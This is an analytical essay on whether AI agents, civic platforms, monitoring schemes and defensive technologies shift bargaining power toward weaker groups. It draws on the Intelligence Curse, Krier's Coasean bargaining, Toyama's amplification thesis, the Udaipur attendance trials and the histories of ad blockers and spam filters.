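Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why employers' and workers' options could shift before AI is much better than people at their jobs. First, employers must pay social contributions and meet safety standards for human staff but face few such costs for AI, so software can be cheaper even when it does the job no better. Second, when people expect machines to take over a kind of work, workers and employers stop investing in the skills it requires, which could leave workers with fewer alternatives well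 before the machines are ready.

### States that no longer need their taxpayers

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten a leader's hold on power by voting or revolting. Their example of an employee's bargaining power is Silicon Valley, where companies offered free gourmet meals and did their programmers' laundry. These perks were meant to keep programmers from leaving for competitors, not to multiply revenue.

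Drago and Laine expect AI to replace junior employees first, with later systems replacing the people above them. When AI can do junior work for a fraction of a salary, most companies will probably start by hiring fewer juniors, since mass dismissals look bad and the early systems will still have glitches. Even reduced hiring would weaken the bargaining position of workers who keep their jobs, because a junior analyst's alternatives are largely vacancies at other firms.

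The essay's title adapts the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with diverse economies. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine expect governments that live on taxes from AI companies to behave much as oil states do. They suggest watching public accounts, and argue that the curse is taking hold if rich countries' budgets start to look like those of oil states. Oil brings in about 75% of Saudi Arabia's state revenue, while corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022.

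They also expect the effect to be worse with AI than with oil. Oil states still need some people to pump the oil and run the ministries, and they have a reason to build other industries because the oil will run out. AI could also do the ministries' work, and it will not run out.

The analogy with oil states is better evidence about bargaining power than about poverty, because oil states differ so much. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource rents of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by arguing that rulers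 who face a credible threat of revolt build welfare states to prevent it. On that account, Oman's sultan did not need his people's taxes but provided public services because refusing to do so would have been dangerous.

Drago and Laine see little hope in this. A regime that makes concessions under threat can withdraw them later, and AI surveillance and cheap armed drones might make revolt impossible. The Omani figures improved over nearly forty years, so such concessions can last. The point about surveillance and drones is harder to answer, because if they work as Drago and Laine fear, the ruler no longer has to worry about revolt.

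Norway is their example of a country that escaped through good government. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, but it was already a stable democracy with a competent bureaucracy when it found the oil, and they doubt that many countries could copy it. Norway is also a weaker test than they suggest. By their own figure, oil supplies only about 30% of the state's revenue, so the government still depends heavily on people who work. We can't tell from Norway's success whether good institutions would survive once a government could do without workers.

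Given this diagnosis, Drago and Laine have doubts about tools that mainly help people negotiate and coordinate. They would like to see such tools, and their own proposals include AI help with contract negotiation, but they are "deeply wary about betting the future of humanity on only that". They expect AI to replace workers before the tools, and the institutions needed to use them, are ready.

They do not trust legislation on its own either, because the incentive to undo a law grows as people's work loses its value. Their main proposal is to keep people economically useful for as long as possible by building AI that complements workers and helping people control their own data. In the wage example, this slows both the fall in the worker's option and the rise in the employer's. They acknowledge that it will not work forever, but think a few more years would give people time to organise politically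 and acquire a stake in the AI economy.

The essay ends by urging young readers to start companies that keep people economically relevant, and Drago co-founded one himself, Workshop Labs. According to *Luke Drago*, his profile at MATS (a training programme for AI safety researchers), the company built models aligned to individual users to combat disempowerment. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), he discusses the company's approach to privacy and how tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have never written down, acts as a barrier to automation. The Cognitive Revolution shared the interview with its own listeners as *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*, and listed open-source AI and products that leave users in control of their data among his remedies.

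An employer can replace an experienced worker more easily once an AI has learned what she knows, so a privacy tool that keeps her know-how out of the training data helps preserve her bargaining power. But she cannot do this alone. If ten colleagues know the same things, the employer needs only one of them to sell that knowledge. The protection would hold only if all ten agreed not to sell, which is close to what a union does.

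Workshop Labs has since joined Thinking Machines Lab, a much larger AI company. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives the company's mission as building AI that extends human will and judgment, and introduces a model that anyone can download and adapt. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) relays a report that the company is in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from the chipmaker Nvidia. So there is plenty of money for this general kind of AI. Evidence that such AI shifts power would have to be more specific, such as workers who got better terms because their employer's AI could not learn their jobs without them.

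### Krier's market of agents

Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) makes the most ambitious case for delegates. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. It usually isn't, because the people affected have to find each other, agree on terms and enforce them. Krier thinks AI agents could lower these transaction costs enough that people could negotiate over many things that governments now regulate.

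In one of his examples, a delivery truck's agent plans a route past the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent asks a high price for diesel fumes, and the truck's agent either pays it or finds another street. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, everyone's agents drop their prices at once. In another example, a factory wants to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition within a nanosecond and name a collective price, acting as a "digital union". People who could not afford a good agent would get vouchers, modelled on Sweden's school vouchers.

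The idea also appears in a programme thesis for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. In it, Obadia (2026) envisages AI agents that represent people faithfully and can mobilise, negotiate and verify cheaply on their behalf.

Krier has identified a large class of disputes in which a better advocate is enough. Suppose an employer owes a cleaner $500 in unpaid wages and a lawyer would cost her $600. Her threat to sue is empty, and the employer knows it. If an agent can file the claim for $10, and she is sure to win, suing would net her $490 and the employer may as well pay. The agent changes her outside option, which the bookkeeper's delegate could not do. This works only because the law already entitles her to the money and a court would make the employer pay.

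Krier's proposal runs into trouble over that entitlement, as he acknowledges. Suppose a factory gains 100 from polluting and residents suffer harm worth 60 (the numbers are again illustrative). If the residents have a right to clean air, the factory must buy their consent. With equal bargaining weights it pays them 80, which leaves them 20 better off than with no pollution. If the factory has the right to pollute, the residents would have to pay it at least 100 to stop. Stopping is worth only 60 to them, so they make no offer and suffer the harm without compensation. The factory pollutes in both cases, and making negotiation easier does not change who bears the loss. The 10,000 residents can use their digital union to name a collective price in a nanosecond, but a factory that already holds a permit has no reason to pay it.

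Krier calls the initial allocation of rights "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". He adds that a poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute for a low price because he needs cash, so even people who start with a right may not get much for it. An agent can represent the farmer's preferences perfectly and still agree to that price, because he would accept it himself. Even if a voucher bought him an agent as good as the factory's, he would still need money urgently, and the agent would have to bargain from that position.

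His answer is to begin with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and let democratic politics change them. He also calls today's democratic institutions slow, captured and dysfunctional, and hopes that agents will improve them by working out what citizens want and deliberating on their behalf. For some decisions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, he would count everyone's vote equally, regardless of wealth. This would matter a great deal if the votes were binding, but somebody has to adopt the new voting system, and the people who benefit from the existing distribution of rights could lose by it. A better account of what citizens want does not give those people a reason to agree to the change.

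Krier discusses a related problem, which he takes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. A government can break its promises to citizens because no higher authority can enforce them. Krier responds that open negotiations would make expropriation and bribery more visible and so politically riskier, and that automated audits would help to catch corruption. Both would help in a country where exposed officials lose elections or go to prison, but less where officials have nothing to fear from the people watching them, which is the situation Drago and Laine predict.

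An example in Krier's essay shows how a voluntary bargain can still be one-sided. A health insurer's agent examines what a customer eats and offers her a lower premium if she lets her own agent discourage her from buying sugar. She can refuse, but the insurer sets the price she then pays. If most customers accept, it may decide that those who refuse are hiding something and charge them more. Her agent cannot help her much unless another insurer will cover her without inspecting her diet.

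One reader argued on the website of the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay, that a world of contracts for everything would favour the rich, who would have better agents and could bribe whoever enforces the contracts. Vouchers are a partial answer, since they guarantee everyone an agent but not an equally good one. Another reader pointed out that some transaction costs are useful signals. For example, AI has made it trivial to send customised CVs, which makes it harder to match people with jobs. That suggests another limit on advocacy, because if every applicant and employer has a capable agent, the bookkeeper's weight may go back to 0.5.

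*The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, also expects agents to reduce transaction costs dramatically, but argues that the results depend on how firms design and make money from the agents, and on whether the agents operate on one platform or several. Access to several platforms gives users outside options. A marketplace risks losing a user's business if the agent can take it elsewhere, whereas an agent confined to that marketplace can only ask for better terms.

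### Tools that change the outside options

Builders can fairly reply that some of their tools do more than help workers argue their case. A tool that helps workers act together can lower the employer's outside option, and a tool that lets a worker produce something on her own can raise her own outside option.

Krier's essay describes a fairly concrete design for collective action. Homeowners negotiating with a developer each privately enter the lowest sum they would accept. Software combines the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and if the developer accepts, it pays everyone at a common price. Exaggerating does not increase a homeowner's own payment and may prevent a deal, so Krier thinks homeowners do best by being honest. Workers could use something similar to decide what they would strike for, without a loud minority setting the demand or anyone having to reveal how badly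 they need the money.

Agreeing on a demand is only part of a strike. The employer's obvious response is to offer a few strikers better terms to come back, and a coalition that forms in a nanosecond could fall apart just as quickly. Software might also help hold it together. Krier suggests automated escrow for enforcing small contracts, and workers could conceivably put money into a shared account and lose it if they went back early. Better software does not settle whether they would sign up or whether the law would allow it. But if they hold together and the employer's option really does fall from 60 to 40, the tool has helped to shift power in a way that better advocacy could not.

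Independent production can do even more for a worker. Suppose AI tools would let the bookkeeper earn 30 by working for herself. As with the dividend, her employer would then have to pay her 35 to keep her. If she could earn 50, her outside option and her employer's would add up to more than the job is worth, so she would leave. Unlike a strike, working for herself does not depend on her colleagues, and it would protect her even if her employer's own option had reached 90.

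If software can replace a bookkeeper at her old firm, it can also replace her when she works for herself, because her prospective clients can buy the same software. AI tools may triple her productivity and still leave her poorer if they make everyone else's bookkeeping nearly free. Independent work therefore works best when she has something clients cannot get from the software, such as knowledge of a local trade or their personal trust. Drago and Laine's argument relies on such advantages, which they expect to become rarer as AI improves.

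Collective action has a similar limit. Workers can only withhold what they contribute, and they contribute less as AI does more of the work. In the wage example, if the employer could get 85 without any workers, only 5 would be left to divide, and even perfectly united workers would get 12.5 each. If it could get 90 without them, a strike would achieve nothing. People can also act together as customers or voters, and tools might help them do that for some time after strikes stop working, as long as companies still need their money and governments still need their votes.

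For the period after that, Drago and Laine propose that everyone should have a closely aligned AI agent that earns money for them, with the state taxing the person's income rather than the agent's activities. They expect such agents to rely on their users' judgment and taste. As long as an agent does, its user has some bargaining power, because clients lose something if she withdraws. If the agent can earn just as much without her, she is living off an asset, like a landlord. Her income then depends on the law that makes the agent hers, and she can no longer defend that law by threatening to stop work.

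## Why the same tool helps some groups and not others

In the wage example, the bookkeeper had a delegate and her employer did not. In practice the employer would probably have a better one, so the bookkeeper's bargaining position could weaken even as she became more capable.

An influential explanation comes from research on computers in poor countries. Kentaro Toyama's *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011) argues that technology multiplies people's existing intent and ability but cannot supply either where it is missing. Toyama contrasts this amplification thesis with "additive" theories, which expect a technology to have much the same effect wherever someone installs it. He cites the education researcher Mark Warschauer, who found that computers could improve well-run schools with strong teachers but did nothing for schools struggling with the basics, or made them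 worse.

Toyama expects technology to widen gaps because the better-off get more out of it. They can buy more of it, and companies design it for customers with money. Africa has an estimated 2,000 languages, yet almost all the software in use there in 2011 was in European languages. The better-off can also do more with the same technology. Toyama imagines giving a researcher and a very poor farmer the same computer and internet connection, and a day to raise money for charity. The researcher would raise far more because of her education, her confidence and the people she knows.

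People also differ in what they want from a technology. Surveys of village computers found that young men mostly used them for entertainment and often ignored software that could have taught them a language or accounting. Toyama does not blame them, because well-paid office workers rarely spend their evenings on career advice either. A farmer whose harvest has always depended on pests, the weather and the local seed merchant has little reason to think that effort will make a difference.

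Toyama's main evidence comes from telecentres, a kind of internet café that governments, charities and companies set up in poor villages. Supporters expected telecentres to bring distance learning, medical advice and government services, and one paper suggested that they could double village incomes. There were some successes, such as a video call with an agricultural expert that rescued a south Indian farmer's okra crop and saved him over a hundred dollars. But a typical rural telecentre cost more than $100 a month to run, most could not earn that much, and many closed within months or years. The few that did well almost always had a devoted charity or a talented entrepreneur behind them.

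Toyama acknowledges that the research on telecentres is limited in rigour. It is also easy to identify a devoted organiser after a telecentre has succeeded. If we infer intent and ability from success, the thesis that technology amplifies them can never be wrong, so a proper test has to measure them before the tool arrives. Some of Toyama's own examples are also hard to reconcile with the thesis. He cites evidence that cable television empowers rural women in India and that programmes with urban values shift attitudes in the countryside. In these cases, the technology seems to have changed what people wanted, not just amplified it.

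A reply to Toyama in Boston Review points out that far more projects fail than succeed even in Silicon Valley, and argues that the successes matter more than the failure rate. This is a fair defence of experimenting. Toyama's later talk at the AAAS, an American scientific society, *Technological Amplification in International Development*, suggests an answer. Toyama grants that many small projects work, but describes technology projects with a meaningful economic effect on a large scale as extremely rare. A small project can have an unusually good organiser, but finding one for every village in India is much harder.

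### A contest in numbers

A simple model shows what amplification does to the weaker side. Suppose a tenants' association and a property company are fighting over a planning decision, and each side's chance of winning depends on its share of their combined strength:

Chance of winning = own strength ÷ (own strength + opponent's strength)

Strength means whatever helps a side win, such as money, staff, members or knowledge. For illustration, the tenants start with a strength of 1 and the company with 3.

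| What the tool does | Tenants' strength | Company's strength | Tenants' chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Doubles both sides | 2 | 6 | 25% |
| Doubles the tenants, triples the company | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| Doubles only the tenants | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Adds 1 to both sides | 2 | 4 | 33% |

If the tool doubles both sides' strength, the tenants write better objections and find more allies, but so does the company, and the tenants' chance stays at 25%. In a survey, the tenants would still report that they liked the tool and had become much more capable. Their chance depends on how much the tool multiplies their strength relative to the company's. The weaker side loses ground only when the stronger side gets the larger multiplier, which Toyama expects because of differences in access, ability and motivation.

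The last row of the table is the additive case, which favours the tenants because one extra unit is a lot to them and little to the company. Whether AI adds or multiplies therefore matters for the tools agenda. In 2011 a computer could not write the farmer's appeal for him. An AI system can, and if it writes equally good appeals for everybody, it supplies some of the ability he lacked, though he would still know few people with money.

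The model suits elections, lawsuits and planning disputes, where someone has to decide between two sides. It is less suited to a wage negotiation, which depends mainly on what each side can do if they don't reach a deal. It also assumes that the winner gets what was decided, although someone usually has to carry out the decision and may not want to.

### Two attendance schemes in Rajasthan

In the 2000s, economists tested two monitoring tools in the Udaipur district of Rajasthan, India. Both produced tamper-resistant staff attendance records, which the charity Seva Mandir collected. One scheme lasted for years, while the other collapsed within a year and a half.

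*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) studied government nurses who staffed small rural health centres. An earlier survey had found the centres closed 56% of the time, mostly because the nurse was absent. The NGO Seva Mandir monitored the nurse every Monday in 33 randomly chosen centres with one nurse, and 39 others served as a comparison. Three times a day, the nurse had to sign a register and stamp it with a locked machine that printed the date and time. The district's chief health officer announced that nurses who missed more than half of their monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence, and that he would suspend them if they did it again.

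Inspectors made unannounced visits to check attendance. From May to October 2006, they found the nurse present on 59% of Monday visits to the monitored centres, against 30% at the others. From November 2006 to June 2007, the figure was 43% in both groups. As attendance at the monitored centres fell, the register showed more "exempt days", on which a nurse had official work elsewhere, and more broken machines, some of which looked as if they had been thrown at a wall. It did not show a matching rise in absences.

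Only the nurses' superiors in the health administration could check whether an exemption was genuine, and they would not share their lists of exempt days. Nurses were reporting more work in the field, where nobody could monitor them, although the number of official meetings had not gone up. Few nurses lost pay in the later months, even though the penalties formally remained in place.

The stamping machines gave accurate information about nurses' attendance to people who had good reasons not to act on it. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the health officials could not openly refuse a scheme that the head of the district wanted, but the nurses were pressing them to end it. Excusing absences let them satisfy both. Villagers did not push back. Most already went to private practitioners or traditional healers, and local governments had little power over the health administration. Even when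 the nurses came to work, the number of patients did not rise.

Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012), in *Incentives Work*, study Seva Mandir's use of cameras in one-teacher schools that it ran itself. In 57 schools, a pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. A day counted if the photographs were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children. Teachers received a base of 500 rupees a month, plus 50 rupees for every day they worked beyond the tenth. Teachers in 56 comparison schools received a flat 1,000 rupees a month.

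During unannounced visits over 30 months, teachers with cameras were absent 21% of the time, compared with 42% for the others. After a year, pupils in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests, a gain similar to those from other successful education programmes. Four years after the scheme began, teacher attendance was still higher in the camera schools, at 72% compared with 61% in the others.

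The cameras would probably have done little without the pay rule. By late in the month, some teachers had missed so many days that they could no longer earn a bonus. Their attendance jumped at the start of the next month, when each day could count towards a bonus again. Attendance did not jump among teachers who had already reached the bonus. Duflo and colleagues also used the attendance records to model how teachers decide whether to work. When they set the bonus to zero, the better versions of the model predicted about the same attendance as in the comparison schools, which suggests that the monitoring itself had little effect.

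The two schemes differed in more than pay. Seva Mandir employed the teachers, wanted them in class and applied the rule itself. The teachers had yearly contracts and many people wanted their jobs, while the regular nurses had tenure. Nurses also have real duties outside the health centre, so a false excuse for absence is harder to detect. The nurses' penalties applied only to those who missed more than half of their monitored days, whereas teachers earned more for every day they worked past the tenth. Nobody varied these features one at a time, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered most.

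Some health centres had a second nurse on a yearly contract, much like the teachers. The scheme's effect on these nurses lasted longer but had essentially disappeared by the end, so job security cannot be the whole explanation. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary by the research network that ran the trial, concludes that supervisors will quickly undermine incentives if they have any discretion over applying them. That goes too far, because Seva Mandir could also have excused its teachers and chose not to. Supervisors' goals seem to matter at least as much as the amount of discretion they have.

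On the whole this supports Toyama, but one result does not fit his expectation that gaps will widen. The teachers took a skills test before the trial. Attendance rose by 24 percentage points among those who scored below the median and by 15 points among the rest, reaching 78% in both groups. A tool can narrow a gap when it comes with a rule that pays everyone for meeting the same standard.

The cameras also shifted power to the employer, Seva Mandir, which could now get teachers to come to work who had previously stayed away. Many teachers liked the scheme, and the children got about 30% more teaching, but Seva Mandir could have dropped it at any time. Villagers who wanted their nurse to come to work would have needed some say over her exemptions or pay, which a better stamping machine could not give them.

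### When governments answer complaints

In Udaipur the monitoring came from above. Other tools let citizens complain directly, in the hope that officials will find them harder to ignore. *When Does ICT-Enabled Citizen Voice Lead to Government Responsiveness?* (Peixoto and Fox, 2016), which began as a World Bank background paper, reviewed 23 such digital platforms, almost all in developing countries. They include systems for reporting potholes and bribes, as well as online petitions and votes on public spending.

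On seven of the 23 platforms, the agency responsible took tangible action in more than half of cases. On four others it did so in at least 20% of cases, and on the remaining twelve in fewer than 20%. Popularity was a poor guide to success. Nearly 300,000 young Ugandans had registered for U-Report, on which the UN children's agency UNICEF polls people by text message and passes the results to members of parliament, but an evaluation found no systematic evidence that it had affected policy. U-Report's users were also not the least powerful people in Uganda, since 47% had some university education and a quarter worked for the government.

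Governments ran four of the seven most successful platforms and were partners in the other three. But government involvement did not guarantee a response. Two other platforms with government partners, Check My School and India's I Paid a Bribe, had low response rates. Publishing complaints made no clear difference on its own, and neither did offline follow-up, which some platforms with low response rates also had.

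Peixoto and Fox explain the pattern by separating officials' capacity to respond from their willingness. Kenya's MajiVoice, for example, tracks each complaint about water services, so managers can see whether anyone has dealt with it. A regulator can also take legal action against companies that miss their standards. These features are very useful to managers who want the pipes fixed. With a few exceptions, however, the platforms Peixoto and Fox studied had not made officials more willing to respond.

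The review covers only platforms with evidence on how agencies responded, and does not claim to be representative. It also cannot show that involving the government causes better responses. Officials presumably prefer to join platforms that will send them problems they are prepared to solve, so a partnership may partly reflect their existing willingness to respond.

One exception is the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul, where residents vote online or by phone on proposals for public investment. Unlike the advisory deliberations Taiwan has held, the vote is legally binding, and winning proposals go into the state budget. Citizens also elect people to monitor what happens next. Officials' willingness matters less under this rule, but it still matters because they have to spend the money. Peixoto and Fox did not assess how much of it officials spent.

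Organisation also seems to matter on the civic platforms. Petitions on Change.org are more likely to succeed when an organisation sponsors them, and campaigns on the Brazilian site Pressure Pan were three times as likely to succeed when the site's staff helped to mobilise people. The staff may simply have picked the most promising campaigns. If they didn't, the results largely fit what Toyama would predict and, encouragingly, suggest that a platform's staff can partly make up for a group's lack of organisation.

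### An AI adviser in Kenya

These platforms left most of the thinking to their users, and AI can take over some of it. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested whether this helps by running an experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya. They randomly assigned the owners to receive either a standard business guide or access through WhatsApp to GPT-4, instructed to act as a Kenyan business adviser.

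On average, the AI adviser had no detectable effect on revenues or profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The difference appears to come from which advice the owners chose to follow, rather than from what they asked or what the AI told them. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes the owner's judgment as the key factor.

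This is better evidence for amplification than the telecentres, because the researchers knew how each business was doing before the adviser arrived. It is also worse for weak performers than an ordinary multiplier would be. If the tenants' tool cut their strength by 10% and the company's tool raised its strength by 15%, the tenants' chance of winning would fall from 25% to about 21%. However, shopkeepers' profits are not the same as strength in a political contest, and estimates for subgroups are less certain than the full-sample average. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and a current system might collect more information about the business first and detect that the owner could not afford a plan before recommending it.

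Weak performers could gain most in other kinds of work. Experiments before the Kenyan one found that generative AI improved people's performance on well-defined writing tasks. If a letter to a landlord only has to cite the right law and ask for the right sum, someone who could not have written it can send the AI's draft as it stands, while a lawyer only saves half an hour. But a shopkeeper deciding whether to cut her prices has to judge whether general advice fits her street, and if her judgment is poor, more advice gives her more ways to go wrong. On this reasoning, AI would narrow the gap between weak and strong performers where people can safely use its output unchanged, and widen it where they have to judge which advice to follow.

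That would be a reason to prefer delegates to advisers, which leave the choice to the user. But a tool can narrow the gap between users without narrowing the gap between them and the other side. If AI brings a firm's weakest clerks up to the level of its best, the clerks become more equal, but the firm can replace its best clerks more easily.

### Can a tool favour the weaker side?

A builder who accepts all this could aim for the row of the table in which only the tenants get stronger. Vitalik Buterin, who cofounded the blockchain Ethereum, proposed something close to this in a 10,000-word essay, which the magazine Fortune covered (Roberts, 2023). He calls it "d/acc", and according to Unchained, a cryptocurrency publication, the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that protect people ahead of those that help to attack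 or control them. He objects to plans that rely on a small group using "extreme and opaque power" wisely. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reports that the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First has since launched a programme inspired by the essay.

In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, Buterin argues, partly from history, that politics should become freer if technology makes everyone harder to attack. He says island powers, which are hard to invade, have tended to value freedom and trade, while people on the Mongolian steppe had to conquer or be conquered. These examples are suggestive at best. Britain was hard to invade and comparatively free at home, but it used the navy that protected it to conquer much of the world.

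Suppose, in the contest model, that a technology doubles the strength of whichever side is defending. If the company tries to evict the tenants, their chance of staying rises from 25% to 40%. But if the tenants are campaigning for a rent cap, the company is the defender, its strength doubles to 6, and their chance of winning falls from 25% to 14%. Technology that favours defence therefore helps weak groups keep what they have but makes it harder for them to win anything new.

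This makes Buterin's programme better suited to gradual disempowerment, in which people still have influence to lose, than to most fights against inequality. Defensive tools would be most useful early on, because later companies and governments would hold most of the power and would be the ones defending it. But some of the loss would involve no attack to defend against, as when an employer buys software and stops hiring.

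The stronger side can also respond. If a tool doubles the tenants' strength to 2, the company gets back to its old 75% by doubling its own to 6. Whether it does so depends on how much money and effort that takes, so a good defensive tool has to be much easier to use than to overcome. Encryption is probably the best example. A person can encrypt a message in an instant, and a government with vastly more computers may still be unable to break the code, though it can hack her phone or arrest her. Few of the tools on the agenda favor the defender even this much. A forecasting system, for instance, works equally well for a landlord and a tenant with the same data, and better for whoever has more private data.

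In a later essay, "Balance of power", Buterin turns from defence to the concentration of power. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies* reports that he sees the state, corporations and uncontrolled civil society as three centres of power, and fears any of them growing too strong. Adversarial interoperability means building products that connect to a dominant company's service without its permission. For example, a small social network might let its users read and answer messages from a large one, so that people can leave the large network without losing touch with their friends.

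In the contest, this tool moves strength from one side to the other. If a challenger with 1 unit of strength takes 1 from a company with 3, each has 2, and the challenger's chance of winning doubles from 25% to 50%. No other tool considered here does so much for the weaker side with so little. But it relies on something the company owns, and the company can change its software to shut the challenger out or sue it for connecting.

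## Who controls the systems that a tool depends on

Many empowerment tools rely on systems that another company controls. An AI delegate runs on a company's computers and reaches shops and employers through software that other companies wrote. Even if the delegate always acts in its owner's interest, those companies largely decide what it can do for her.

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, compare the histories of four older technologies that promised to act for their users: ad blockers, spam filters, automated investment advisers and the recommender systems that choose what people see online. For each one, they ask who controlled what it ran on, what it could know and what goal it pursued. They find that a tool can serve each user better while weakening contestation, which is affected people's organised ability to challenge and change how a system is set up. They explain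 this by depoliticization, a political science term for turning an open political choice into a technical or expert matter that is hard to challenge.

### How ad blockers gained ground and lost some of it

When someone opens a web page, their browser sends requests to many servers, some of which belong to advertising companies. An ad blocker is a program inside the browser that cancels the requests to advertising companies and hides any ads that still get through. It needs a list of what to block and a browser that lets it cancel requests and hide ads.

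Volunteers supplied the standard ad-blocking list, EasyList. It was public, and anyone who disagreed with an entry could argue for a change or copy the list and maintain a different version. Gamba and colleagues cite an estimate that the ad blocker Adblock Plus had about 100 million users by the late 2010s.

Ad blockers shifted power from publishers to readers. Publishers had been able to refuse readers who wanted articles without ads, but now millions read them that way without any change in law or ownership. Publishers sued in Germany and lost. About 6–7% of high-traffic sites installed software to detect blockers, and the volunteers wrote new rules to defeat it. In experiments on the Forbes website, shutting out people with blockers reduced engagement, especially among less loyal readers, presumably because they had other things to read.

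In 2011, Eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, introduced its Acceptable Ads programme, which let through ads that met its criteria for size, placement, animation and labelling, and charged larger advertisers for a place on the approved list. This shifted the dispute from whether people could block advertising to which ads would get through and at what price. The German courts upheld the programme too. Raymond Hill, who developed a rival blocker called uBlock Origin, refused to join it and left the choice of lists to each user.

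In 2017 the Coalition for Better Ads, which Google had founded with trade associations and publishers, produced its own standard, using consumer surveys to define unacceptable kinds of ad. Neither consumer groups nor the volunteers who kept the lists were formally represented in the coalition, and it had no procedure for challenging a decision. In Gamba and colleagues' account, Google's Chrome browser began enforcing the standard for all its users in 2019. People who had never installed a blocker were probably glad to lose the worst ads, but the largest seller of the advertising in question now had most of the say over which ads were acceptable.

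Google also announced Manifest V3 in 2019, a redesign of what extensions can do in Chrome, and phased it in over the following years. Previously, a blocker could inspect each request as it happened and decide whether to cancel it. Now it has to give Chrome a limited set of rules in advance, and Chrome applies them. Google did not ban any blocker or remove any rule from the volunteers' lists, but Chrome could no longer run those lists in full.

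Firefox kept the old interface, and uBlock Origin still works there without restrictions. Brave, a browser that shares Chrome's underlying code, applies the volunteers' lists itself. The comparison with Firefox is the best evidence in the paper, because the lists and volunteers were the same and only the browser differed. Switching to Firefox restores a user's blocker, but Google's rules still apply to everyone who stays on Chrome. Google might reconsider if enough people left, but uBlock Origin on Firefox accounts for only a single-digit percentage of browsing.

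### Better spam filters that fewer people can challenge

The change went further with spam. In the late 1990s, people who ran mail servers began sharing lists of internet addresses known to send spam. Organisations such as Spamhaus and SpamCop maintained lists with volunteers' help, and any server operator could use them. The lists sometimes blocked a whole range of addresses by mistake, cutting off innocent senders across a region. But the criteria for listing were fairly open, and a sender could ask for removal, complain in public forums or go to court.

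From the mid-2000s, spammers increasingly sent their mail through networks of hijacked home computers, which made lists of addresses less useful. Large email providers responded with software that learned to recognise spam from all their customers' messages. The more mail a provider handled, the better its filter became, so small operators could not keep up. The industry came to coordinate its standards mainly through M3AAWG, a body that restricts its membership and does not publish its proceedings.

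Gamba and colleagues report that far less spam now reaches inboxes at the large providers than in the mid-2000s. Over the same period, the organised ability to challenge the filters collapsed. A small organisation whose newsletter disappears usually cannot find out why, because the reason is in a provider's private data.

Ordinary users may not have lost much. The people who used to argue about blocklists were mostly server administrators and senders, and some of the senders were spammers. A tenants' association that cannot reach its own members has a serious complaint, but most people would probably prefer a clean inbox to a debate they never took part in. Gamba and colleagues concede that their cases do not settle whether cleaner inboxes required the loss of organised challenge. One finding they cite suggests that there were other ways to fight spam. Researchers who traced the spam business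 in 2011 found that much of its revenue passed through a few payment channels, and cutting those off would not have required anyone to read more mail.

### Rules that left the details to companies

Regulators sometimes revisit a choice that companies have made for themselves. Robo-advisers, or automated investment services, ask a client about her finances and attitude to risk, put her in a risk category and buy her a matching set of funds. Studies between about 2018 and 2020 found that some of the questions did not affect the result, and that two services could give a client the same risk label but very different investments. New investors were also the least likely to change the default, which benefited companies that earned money from their own funds or from paying little interest on clients' spare cash.

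A European law on financial markets, MiFID II, forced these companies to document how they assessed risk. They complied, but Gamba and colleagues argue that the companies kept their discretion by building it into the wording of the questionnaires and the choice of default funds. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed to apply conflict-of-interest rules to the algorithms themselves, then withdrew the proposal in 2025 after the industry opposed it. Advisers still have an older duty to act in their clients' interest, but a client who invokes it has to show that a default harmed her, and the company knows far more about its defaults than she does.

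Recommender systems never went through a period of open debate. Around 2011 and 2012, YouTube switched from optimising mainly for clicks to optimising for watch time. Viewers had no part in the decision. They may well have benefited, because optimising for clicks had rewarded misleading titles, but longer viewing also sells more advertising. A browser extension can reorder a YouTube feed, but it works only with the videos YouTube has already picked and has no access to the ones YouTube passed over. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to offer at least one set of recommendations that is not based on profiling the user. Early audits found that companies had done little to provide this choice.

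### What keeps a system open to challenge

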